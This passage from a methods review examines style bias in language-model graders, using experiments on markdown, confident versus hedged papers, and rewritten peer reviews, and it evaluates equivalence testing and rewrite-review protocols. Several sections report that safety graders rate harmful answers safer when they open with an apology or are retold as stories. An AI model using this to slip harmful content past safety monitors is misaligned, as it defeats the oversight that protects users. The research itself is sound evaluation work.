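Soumik tested eight remedies against the basic prompt. Asking the grader to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown most consistently. Claude's score for this preference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Both graders still strongly preferred markdown, and the instruction increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five graders, as the table shows. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead graders to see longer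 answers as more thorough.

Swapping the order of the answers and calling disagreements a tie changed the markdown scores by no more than 0.06. A small change is expected, because if a grader picks markdown in both orders, its verdict doesn't change. The combined prompt left Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74, lowered Llama from 0.40 to 0.35 and raised Claude from 0.68 to 0.73.

The combined prompt did improve agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. Claude's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its bias towards markdown increased slightly. A developer who checked only agreement with people would think the prompt had fixed the grader.

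The paper is inconsistent about how many of these gains in agreement are statistically significant. When a study runs many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so Soumik applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each. Three gains remain significant according to the abstract, but two according to the discussion. The mismatch may come from using two different tests. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning has a p-value of 0.0009 in a regression that accounts for repeated use of the same questions, but 0.004 in a simpler paired test, and only the first meets the corrected threshold. This doesn't affect the style results, because the tests cover only agreement with people. The changes in the lean towards markdown weren't tested this way, and with 50 questions the smaller ones could easily be noise.

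Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before grading, or telling the grader to disregard formatting, but the experiment included neither strategy. Converting the answers should work almost by definition for markdown, because it removes the difference, but it would also discard useful tables and code blocks. Telling the grader to disregard formatting depends on whether it can follow that instruction.

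### Style set against correctness or safety

Comparing two presentations of the same answer shows whether a grader prefers one style, but not whether that preference is strong enough to make it choose a worse answer. Testing that requires pairs in which the more polished answer has worse content.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) builds pairs of this kind with Llama 3.3-70B as the editor. To test formatting, it adds typeset equations, step headers and labels to wrong mathematics answers and leaves the correct ones as plain text. To test authority, it adds invented citations and scholarly jargon to false answers. It uses 500 samples for each bias and randomises the position of the correct answer. One remedy it tests is a warning about the specific bias before the grader reads the answers, much like the instruction Soumik recommends.

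The study edits both answers in each pair, improving the look of the wrong one and degrading the correct one. This makes a bias toward style easier to elicit, but the result is harder to interpret. If the editor removes useful working from a correct solution, a grader may prefer the wrong one partly because the correct one is now less convincing on substance. Interpreting the result also requires the grader's accuracy on the unedited pairs, since a grader that can't do the mathematics will make mistakes whatever the formatting.

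Soumik used an existing set of this type, LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 83.5% of 200 pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 74.0%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy to 87.0%. Judging in both orders lowered accuracy for all five graders, with GPT-4o falling from 73.4% to 62.3%. Counting a disagreement between the two orders as a tie is sensible when the answers are equally good, but a tie is always wrong on LLMBar.

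In safety evaluations, an apology is a good clue that an answer is safe, because AI systems often apologize at the start when they refuse a dangerous request. But a grader that relies on this clue will misjudge a harmful answer that opens with "I'm sorry".

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests for this by adding such features, which it calls artifacts, to answers. Three were new and closely tied to safety: an apology, a citation, and an offer to help with something else. Safe answers to questions about misinformation often cite sources, and offers of other help commonly follow refusals. The study includes the offer partly because of the halo effect, people's tendency to let a good impression in one area affect their judgment in another. It also tests length and position, which earlier work had studied outside safety.

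Except in the length test, the study adds the same text to every answer. This is a cleaner intervention than a rewrite, which could drop a caveat or soften a dangerous instruction. An apology in front of harmful instructions leaves them as usable as before, so a grader that then rates the answer safer is wrong on any reasonable safety rubric. Citations are less clear, because a real source can make a claim easier to check, while an irrelevant one only makes it look reliable. The study's full title gives its conclusion, that language models as safety evaluators "are not robust to artifacts".

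Such a grader would rank a system that usually apologises as safer than one that refuses without apologising, even if both refuse the same requests.

### Looking for features that nobody listed

In every experiment so far, researchers tested a feature they already suspected. Newer graders can do better on a fixed list of biases and still have weak points. Zhou and colleagues report a bias sensitivity rate of 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged over all their bias types and not only style. They still describe the Claude model as highly susceptible to several of the biases. These rates don't measure sensitivity to features that aren't on the list.

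*BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to search automatically for biases that haven't been listed in advance. It also provides JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of an existing grader benchmark. Even strong graders had error rates above 50% on it, which is worse than chance if each pair has one right answer and the grader must choose. But the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, so this rate doesn't estimate how often the same graders fail on ordinary answers.

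An automatic search can find features that change a grader's verdicts without showing that people would object to them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), by Hamin Koo, Chanjoo Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University and Microsoft Research, addresses this problem. Jung reports that NeurIPS has accepted the paper. Its framework, HUB-J, first looks at pairs where a model grader and people disagreed, to find features of the answers that explain the grader's choice. It then takes pairs where the grader and people agreed, adds one feature to an answer and records how often the grader's verdict changes.

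It makes sense to start with the cases where the grader agreed with people, because a reversal then moves it away from a verdict that people supported. But those people rated the original pair, and unless they also rate the edited pair, some of the reversals could be ones they would have made too.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the researchers drew on 1,830 cases of "unanimous mismatches" between people and models in five public datasets. The mean reversal rates for the five features were:

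| Feature added | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 39.4% of cases when the answer was turned into a comprehensive list, and in 36.6% of cases in a separate set when the answer's length changed. The introductory summary of the EconoTimes article gives 28.6% as the mean over all five features, but the body gives it as the rate for lists alone, and the five rates average about 16%.

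GPT-4o's 39.4% reversal rate isn't directly comparable with its markdown score of +0.10 in *Judging the Judges*. A reversal rate counts changed verdicts on pairs whose answers differ, including verdicts that would have changed through noise alone. The edits also differ, because turning an answer into a comprehensive list may add items, while a change to markdown is meant to add only layout. Focusing an answer on implementation may also change its substance, because practical steps are often exactly what a user asked for. Professional tone and jargon are more clearly matters of style, and they reversed fewer verdicts.

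HUB-J also includes a correction that requires no retraining of the grader. It uses regression to estimate each feature's effect on the grader's preference, then subtracts it, as AlpacaEval does for length. For example, if a grader favours a list-formatted answer by 0.5 on the log-odds scale and the estimated effect of a list is 0.8, subtracting that effect leaves −0.3, and the corrected verdict goes to the other answer.

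EconoTimes reports that the adjustment corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by the biases. It gives no figure for how many sound verdicts the adjustment overturned, which is also a risk with the length corrections.

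## Scoring experiments: what happens to a score when the text is rewritten

To look for a style effect in single-answer grading, researchers score the original text, score a meaning-preserving rewrite in a separate call, and subtract:

dᵢ = score of rewrite i − score of original i

If the rewrites keep the substance of the originals, the average difference in score between each original and its rewrite estimates the effect of style, in points on the grader's scale. A developer can compare this estimate directly with the gap between two systems' average scores. The grader scores each version separately, so it can't notice that one is a rewrite of the other and call a tie.

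The score difference between an original text and its rewrite is noisy because it includes the random variation of two separate gradings. Researchers therefore also need to measure how much a score changes when the grader scores the same text twice.

### Testing 29 measures of a good peer review

Peer review is a popular setting for these experiments. Conferences receive more papers than reviewers can easily handle, and language models now help write and rate reviews. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) studied the rating step, using 674 reviews that people had written for the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and six language-model rewrites of each, 4,044 in total. The rewrites were meant to change the wording and presentation but keep every judgment, argument and recommendation, and people who compared a sample of the pairs mostly agreed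 that they did.

GPT-5-mini then scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 metrics from four published systems for rating reviews: ReviewEval, REMOR, RottenReviews and ScholarPeer. Each metric kept its original prompt and rubric. The researchers left out metrics that explicitly score presentation, such as clarity and readability, so rewording should not affect any of the 29.

They ran two statistical tests on each metric. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether scores shift consistently in one direction. Suppose the scores of five reviews change by +4, +2, −1, +3 and +5 points. The test ranks these changes by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. The ranks of the positive changes add up to 14, and the negative change has rank 1. If rewriting had no consistent effect, the two totals would usually be close. Five reviews are too few to rule out chance,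 but with hundreds of pairs, lopsided totals are strong evidence of a shift.

A non-significant Wilcoxon result doesn't show that a metric is stable, because the study may simply have too little data. Showing stability takes an equivalence test. The researchers used a version called two one-sided tests, or TOST. It starts from a bound δ, the largest average shift that they would treat as negligible, and then computes

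t₁ = (mean shift + δ) / standard error

t₂ = (δ − mean shift) / standard error

A large t₁ shows that the true shift is above −δ, and a large t₂ shows that it is below +δ. The metric passes only if both are large. The test assumes that the shift is at least as big as the bound until the data show otherwise, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

Amirshahi and colleagues set δ at 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences, which is conventionally considered a small effect. Because they tested 29 metrics, they required a p-value below 0.05/29, or about 0.0017, for each test.

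Overall Score, a RottenReviews metric that runs from 0 to 100, fails these tests. Rewriting raised it by 5.573 points on average, about nine times the equivalence bound of 0.617 (0.2 times the differences' standard deviation of 3.085). The Wilcoxon p-value was around 10⁻¹⁵², and the equivalence test's p-value was 1.000, the highest possible value.

ReviewEval's Actionability Score, which runs from 0 to 1, passed the rewriting test. It rose by 0.001 when the text was rewritten, within the equivalence bound of 0.012. The Wilcoxon test found no significant shift (p = 0.909), and the equivalence test gave strong evidence that any true shift is smaller than the bound (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸).

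Of the 29 metrics, 23 shifted significantly and failed the equivalence test. The other six passed it and showed no significant shift. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5-mini as the grader, 24 of the 29 metrics got the same classification. Newer models have since replaced both graders.

### Counts held steady and impressions moved

The six stable metrics are ReviewEval's Total Insights, Actionable Insights and Actionability Score, and REMOR's measures of criticism, of comments on materials and methods, and of comments on results and discussion. Here are some of them alongside metrics that shifted:

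| Metric | Scale | Average shift after rewriting | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Insights (ReviewEval) | Count | −0.356 | 0.915 | Stable |
| Actionability Score (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.001 | 0.012 | Stable |
| Criticism (REMOR) | 0–1 | +0.017 | 0.033 | Stable |
| Overall Depth (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.058 | 0.030 | Shifted |
| Actionability (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.291 | 0.062 | Shifted |
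| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.383 | 0.061 | Shifted |
| Analytical Depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.192 | 0.156 | Shifted |

Amirshahi and colleagues argue that the stable metrics depend on specific things a reader can identify in the text. A review that makes four criticisms still makes four after an editor smooths the sentences, so a count barely changes. Scores for comprehensiveness, fairness and overall quality depend on a general impression, which fluent, well-organised prose can improve. For example, ReviewEval's actionability metric, one of its insight measures, hardly moved, while RottenReviews' broad actionability rating rose by about 6% of its scale.

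The pattern has exceptions. REMOR also measures how much of a review consists of praise, examples or suggested solutions. These are fairly concrete too, but all three rose. The researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results and didn't test it separately. It is still a reasonable guide for writing a rubric, although counting items doesn't always show whether a reviewer identified the most important flaw.

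All five ScholarPeer scores fell, by 0.27 to 1.19 points on a ten-point scale. The grader is prompted to score each review against one that a person wrote. The researchers suggest that it marked the rewrites down because they read less like the human reference. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the direction of the results. If the rewrites had only lost content, the RottenReviews scores should have fallen as well. Style can therefore still affect a grader that has a human reference, and the reference may lead it to reward similarity to that text.

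### How much the result depends on the bound

Six rewrites of the same review have the same arguments, and several reviews often discuss the same paper. The pairs are therefore not independent, as Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge. A rough correction for this is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of rewrites per review and r measures how alike their score differences are. With six rewrites and an r of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the 4,044 pairs carry as much information as about 1,160 independent ones, and the standard errors are nearly twice as large.

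A correction of that size wouldn't change the result for Overall Score, whose shift is far too large, but it would affect closer results. REMOR's Criticism metric passed the equivalence test with a p-value of 0.001, or a margin of about three standard errors. The correction would cut that margin to about 1.6 standard errors, too little to pass. It would also make the Wilcoxon test less likely to find a shift, so Criticism would probably end up unclassified, with neither a shift nor stability established.

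The choice of bound is a bigger problem. A bound of 0.2 standard deviations depends on how much the differences vary, which has little to do with the gaps between systems that people want to detect. Total Insights has a large spread, so its bound is nearly one insight per review. The metric therefore counts as stable even though rewriting alone shifts it by 0.36 on average, a large shift for a developer checking whether a new reviewing system produces half an insight more than the old one. Random noise in the grader also widens the spread, so a noisier grader gets a looser bound.

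RottenReviews' Relevance Alignment has the opposite problem. It rose by 0.012 on a five-point scale, a trivial change for almost any purpose, but it fails because its scores vary so little that the bound is also 0.012.

The same metric passed in an earlier, anonymous draft of *Judging a Review by its Cover*, which counts seven stable metrics. Both versions report the same average shifts, but the spread is smaller in the published one, so the metric no longer passes. Relevance Alignment's bound fell from 0.026 to 0.012, and Overall Score's from 1.030 to 0.617. The draft describes 4,044 separate pairs for every metric, while the published version averages the RottenReviews scores across each paper's reviews. Averages vary less than single scores, which probably explains the smaller bounds.

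A better bound would depend on the decision the scores are used to make. If a two-point gap between systems would change which one a developer releases, the bound might be one point, however much the scores vary.

### Confident papers and hedged papers

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on conference papers, with newer graders. They took 504 anonymised submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each. Two versions differed in whether they used features that linguists associate with native or non-native academic English. The other two differed in how much confidence they expressed. Six graders, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

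This design compares one rewrite with another, whereas Amirshahi and colleagues compared rewrites with human originals. If a grader gives higher scores to text just because a language model has edited it, both versions benefit and the effect cancels out.

The researchers also had each grader review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of the repeated ratings was about 0.5 points for four of the graders, 0.85 for GLM-4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Since each rewrite got only one review, a one-point difference on a single paper means little, particularly for Gemini. An average over 504 papers is much more precise.

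The confident version usually came out ahead:

| Grader | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
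| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The last two columns count papers for which only one version scored above 4.5, the study's threshold for acceptance. Gemma and Qwen scored nearly everything above 4.5, so their decisions almost never changed.

These percentages include changes due to noise. Gemini 3.5 Flash also changed its decision on 22% of papers between the native and non-native versions, even though it favored neither. So the useful figure is the difference between the two directions, which is 5 percentage points for Gemini and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An 18-point difference is a large effect on a conference's decisions.

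Macharla Vasu and colleagues' comparison with the original papers suggests that the graders mainly penalise hedging, although they conclude that the graders "systematically reward confident rhetoric". All six graders scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The hedged papers contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. In a further test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Removing emphatic expressions had a smaller effect, significant only for Claude.

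Heavy hedging may well change the substance too. The study illustrates the method with a passage from its own introduction, which describes changing a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content". The hedged version changes this to "while seeking to preserve" the content. Saying that you tried to do something is a weaker claim than saying that you did it, so a careful human reviewer might reasonably give the hedged version a lower score. An automatic check of factual consistency also gave the hedged versions the lowest score of the four, 0.895 out of 1, which rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedges and emphatic expressions.

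None of the six graders had a significant preference between the native and non-native English versions. As a positive control, to check that the experiment could detect a preference, the researchers told three graders to place substantial weight on linguistic style. All three then favoured the native versions, by ratios of between 2.2 and 6.8 to one. The experiment can therefore detect a strong preference, but without an equivalence test it can't rule out a weak one.

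### Telling the grader to ignore style

The non-native versions of the ICLR papers were grammatical and fit for publication, unlike much student writing. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing. They made three rougher versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. An informal algebra solution, for example, begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

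Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models that newer releases have replaced, scored all 240 answers from 1 to 10 with almost no randomness. The prompt told them to grade content and included the instruction "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style." A second instruction covered informal and non-standard English. The essays lost points anyway:

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
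|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. When Llama was the grader, the losses from informal language had a standard deviation of only about 0.45, so nearly every essay lost around two points. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 results was significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics when Qwen was the grader.

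The instruction didn't eliminate the penalty, and Jadhav and colleagues call this a failure of prompt-based debiasing. But the experiment didn't test the models without it, so we can't tell whether the instruction reduced the penalty. The results also don't support the suggestion that the bias is too deep in the models for a prompt to correct.

The contrast between subjects is also less clear than it looks. The mathematics and programming answers were correct and fairly simple, and the graders gave most of the mathematics answers near-perfect marks, which left little room for a difference. In an argumentative essay, turning formal prose into slang can blur a distinction or weaken an argument. The researchers gave each question a human score for its content, but no independent reader scored the rewritten essays, so some of the two-point loss could be deserved.

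Small edits can change meaning too. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 72B as a grader of short answers to science questions. Paraphrasing the answers had a negligible effect on the model's accuracy, but automatically replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy more than typos did. The researchers examined two answers that the model had wrongly rejected after substitution and found that the new words could change the meaning or break the grammar. If a synonym is the wrong word in a science answer, the lower score isn't a style effect.

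### Rewrites that change the meaning

A grader that gave every text a 7 would show no style effect in any of these experiments. To catch such a grader, some studies add meaning-changing controls, which are versions whose substance is deliberately better or worse. A good grader should score these versions differently but keep its score when only the style changes.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used this approach to build the SciStyleBench benchmark. It contains 600 research ideas from NeurIPS and ICLR papers, each in 15 versions created partly with DeepSeek-V3. Some versions change only the presentation, making the idea wordier, more confident, more visionary or more insistent on its novelty. Three change the substance. The hollow version keeps the persuasive presentation but removes the support for the idea, the flawed version contains a logical weakness,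 and the enriched version adds information. Mixed versions change both presentation and substance, for example by stating a flawed idea in confident language.

The benchmark has three measures. The Style Bias Index is the average size of

|(J_styled − J_plain) − (J_paraphrase − J_plain)|

where J is the grader's score. The score of the plain version cancels out, so the index is simply the average absolute difference between a styled version and a paraphrase. Because the differences have no sign, noise increases the index. A grader with no style preference, whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, would have an index of about 0.56. The index therefore needs a comparison with repeated gradings of the same text before anyone can attribute it to style.

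The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score, for example, when the plain version outscores the flawed one. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak one in persuasive language. Under both measures, a tie counts as a failure.

These are the averages for four general-purpose open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3.5 27B and DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without extra help:

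| Setup | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt to consider the influence of style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Style notes from a general language model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Style notes from a specially trained model | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The meaning-changing controls matter most for OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers. When it graded the ideas alongside background literature from their field, it stopped distinguishing good ideas from bad ones, a failure Ji and colleagues call score collapse. Its Style Bias Index was 0.078, which looks excellent, but its other two scores were both zero.

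Prompting the grader to think about style didn't reliably help. It made Qwen3.5 4B worse on all three measures. With no background literature, DeepSeek-V3.2's index fell from 0.487 to 0.257, which looks like an improvement on its own, but its recognition of substance also fell, from 0.76 to 0.48.

The specially trained model reads an idea, names its style and describes how far that style departs from neutral writing, then adds an instruction not to reward it. The grader stays the same. This gave the best balance, mostly by improving the recognition of substance, while the Style Bias Index hardly changed. But the model was trained to handle the same kinds of variation that the benchmark tests, so it may do less well on styles it hasn't seen.

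Style could also affect which ideas a research group pursues. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the plain ranking. Membership of the top five changed by 4.6%, and of the top 30 by 15.9%. Noise would cause some turnover even without a change in style.

### Checking against a second reading of the same text

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name from the RAND Corporation that includes both kinds of control. The tool has a language model change the layout, wording or length of benchmark answers, or reverse their meaning so that the correct verdict changes. It also repeats some answers unaltered. People can inspect the new versions before the graders see them.

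The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The figures below are the average share of gradings that matched the expected score on three benchmarks: student essays from Persuade, potentially harmful answers from HarmBench, and answers about national-security risks from FORTRESS.

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text graded again | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
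| Changes to spacing or indentation (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Meaning reversed | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Only the HarmBench results, with drops of 6 to 18 percentage points, fit Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting changes cause larger drops than changes of wording. On the essays, which have a six-point scale, the graders matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time on unaltered text (first row), so the low scores on the layout tests don't show that layout was responsible. On FORTRESS, two of the three layout tests scored almost the same as the unaltered text, and paraphrasing caused a far larger drop.

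With about ten items per test on each benchmark, one different verdict changes a grader's result by roughly ten percentage points. The measure also compares the grader's score with the expected score, not with the score the same grader gave the original text. A grader that consistently marks one point too low would fail every test even if its scores were stable.

A developer who tests graders only for style could easily choose one that misses dangerous answers. On FORTRESS, where the graders handled layout changes best, they recognised only half of the answers whose meaning had been reversed, and individual graders ranged from 30% to 70%. On a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the researchers edited records of AI agents at work so that the agent's conduct broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the 16 records correctly, and each of the other three graders judged 14 correctly.

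### Shorter passages in search results

Search engines need people to judge whether a passage answers a query, and language models increasingly do this work too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models (three to eight billion parameters) rate passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as summaries and as longer versions. The same model checked whether each version kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

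Active and passive versions had nearly identical effects on ratings. Summaries consistently got lower ratings. Longer versions raised ratings that started low but could reduce ratings that started high.

That last pattern may be partly a statistical artefact. The researchers selected passages by the grader's first rating. If ratings are noisy, some passages got a 0 by bad luck, and on a second rating a 0 can only stay the same or go up, while a 3 can only stay the same or go down. This effect, regression to the mean, would appear even if the grader read the same text twice. It can't explain the result for summaries, whose ratings fell consistently. But a summary may leave out the detail that answers the query, and only the model that wrote the summary checked for this.

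### Dangerous answers told as stories

The harm from a style effect in a safety grader depends on its direction. If a harmful answer gets a lower danger rating because of how it reads, a developer may release a system that should have failed. *Safer or Luckier?*, which compared answers in pairs, found that adding apologies to answers swayed most of its graders. It also reports that graders that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to sway.

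*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested graders that label one answer at a time as safe or unsafe. Another language model rewrote the answers as bullet points, in the formal tone of a news report, or as stories. The storytelling style had the worst effect, raising the false negative rate (the share of unsafe answers labeled safe) by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard.

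By contrast, Llama Guard's false positive rate, the share of safe answers that it labels unsafe, rose by 0.06. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four graders, and the news style had mixed effects. None of these rewrites was designed to fool the graders, so an AI system that tends to write in narrative form could get a better safety score by accident.

*Know Thy Judge* reports that retelling these dangerous answers as stories had virtually no impact on human judgments of them. Most of the answers therefore probably did not lose a quantity or a step that someone would need to act on them, which could have made "safe" the right label.

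## Semantic-equivalence review: checking that the rewrite says the same thing

Every rewriting experiment depends on the rewrite keeping the substance of the original. If a grader gives an answer 6 out of 10 and its rewrite 7, the extra point may be a style effect, or it may be a fair reward for a reason that the rewrite added. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone, so someone has to read both versions and compare what they say.

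Language models write nearly all of these rewrites, and they often change more than researchers ask them to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. The edits significantly altered the meaning even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) found that people revised arguments with self-contained edits that kept the meaning, while models scattered edits through the text and tended to change its meaning notably.

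Changing one word can change the meaning of a short text. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) give examples from a small Microsoft model. It turned advice about a service provider's record on "obligations" into advice about its "debts", and it expanded "A.A." to "Al-Anon", a different organisation.

### A review protocol

Studies that check their rewrites do so in different ways, but their better practices fit together into one procedure. It starts with a list of things to compare. In a human study by Tadimeti and colleagues, raters accepted reordered sentences and synonyms, but they strongly penalised small shifts in fact, changes in implied intent and inferences that the original didn't support. These invented examples show the kinds of change that reviewers should look for:

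| What to compare | Original | Rewrite that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | The baselines are weak. | The baselines are weak because they are outdated. |
| Numbers | Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. | Accuracy fell by 3%. |
| Negation | The proof doesn't rule out ties. | The proof rules out ties. |
| Certainty | The drug may help. | The drug helps. |
| Causal order | Sales fell after the price rise. | The price rise cut sales. |
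| Omissions | Take two tablets with food. | Take two tablets. |
| Implied intent | Have you considered a larger sample? | Your sample is too small. |

The review itself then has five steps.

1. Write a question that fits the purpose of the scores. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which deals with paraphrased factual questions, told annotators to accept a paraphrase only if it did not "add, remove, or change key entities, relations, conditions, or the answer-bearing intent". For a graded answer, the question could be whether a careful marker with the same rubric would have any reason to score the two versions differently.

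2. Hide the grader's scores from the reviewers, along with the result that the researchers hope for. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), which rewords instructions for AI agents, three annotators finished before any agent ran, and their guidelines gave no expected agreement rate. This was a sensible precaution, since the annotators came from the researchers' own group.

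3. Give each pair to two reviewers who work separately. Each one rates faithfulness from 1 to 5 and also answers yes or no to the question of equivalence. The rating picks up small changes, and the yes-or-no answer forces a decision about whether they matter. A reviewer who notices a change should write down what it was and whether the rewrite gained or lost content.

4. Adjudicate the disagreements. In the agent study, a majority of the three annotators accepted 324 of 328 pairs. The researchers then checked all 39 split votes against a reference list of objects in the agents' environment. They judged 30 of them equivalent and 8 ambiguous, and they rejected one in which "fork" had become "tine". Since the majority had turned down only four pairs, at least five of these nine doubtful ones had passed the vote.

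5. Analyse the scores with all pairs, then without the pairs that both reviewers rejected, then without the pairs that either reviewer rejected. If the average shift barely moves, bad rewrites didn't cause it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how consistently models answer reworded questions, repeated its analysis under progressively stricter equivalence filters and reached the same conclusions each time.

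Removing pairs that fail the review discards heavy rewrites more often than light ones. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that four researchers compared 282 rewritten scientific claims with the originals and judged 81.8% consistent. The share was 90.0% when the rewriting model had only inserted a decorative word such as "noteworthy", but 74.5% when it had polished the claim to impress reviewers. An estimate based on the remaining pairs may therefore understate how strongly a grader responds to heavy polishing.

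### Fifty pairs of peer reviews

The rewriting experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, in which 23 of 29 metrics for peer reviews shifted, depends on a check that the rewrites kept the reviews' meaning. Three computer science graduate students annotated 50 randomly drawn pairs of original and rewritten reviews, with two students per pair. Each student rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the rewrite kept the review's content. They also answered yes or no to whether both versions would give a paper's author essentially equivalent feedback, a question that suits the purpose of a review.

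The three students' average ratings were 4.28, 4.96 and 4.28. The two ratings of a pair were within a point of each other in 90% of cases. On the yes-or-no question, 94% of the annotations were "yes", and each pair's two raters gave the same answer 92% of the time.

These percentages imply that six of the 100 annotations (two for each of the 50 pairs) were "no". The students disagreed on four pairs, which accounts for four of the six. The other two must come from a single pair that both students rejected, which leaves 45 pairs that both accepted.

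Amirshahi and colleagues don't report any adjudication of the four split pairs or say whether the students knew the hypothesis. They also couldn't run the last step of the protocol, because the students read only about 1% of the 4,044 rewrites and nobody knows which of the others would have failed, so a calculation has to replace that step.

### Could a few bad rewrites explain the shift?

The largest shift on a 100-point scale was in Overall Score, a RottenReviews metric, which rose by 5.573 points on average. Let p be the share of rewrites that changed the substance, and suppose that every faithful rewrite left the score exactly where it was. Then

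average shift = p × average shift among the unfaithful rewrites

With p at 6%, the unfaithful rewrites would need an average shift of 5.573 / 0.06, or about 93 points. Each one would have to lift a review from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, which is absurd for rewrites that a student might call equivalent. Less generous assumptions give smaller numbers, but they are still large:

| Share of unfaithful rewrites | Source of the figure | Shift each would need |
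|---|---|---|
| 6% | Share of annotations that were "no" | 93 points |
| 10% | Pairs with at least one "no" (5 of 50) | 56 points |
| 22% | Upper end of the 95% interval for 5 of 50 | 26 points |

The last row allows for the small sample, since fifty pairs are too few to distinguish a true failure rate of 4% from one of 20%. If the rate were 22%, each bad rewrite would have to contribute 26 points instead of 93 for the explanation to hold. That is still implausible, but much less so.

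The spread of the shifts gives a tighter limit. If 6% of the rewrites moved by 93 points and the rest stayed put, the shifts would have a standard deviation of about 22 points. The actual figure is 3.085. In any set of shifts with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share that differ from zero is at least

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

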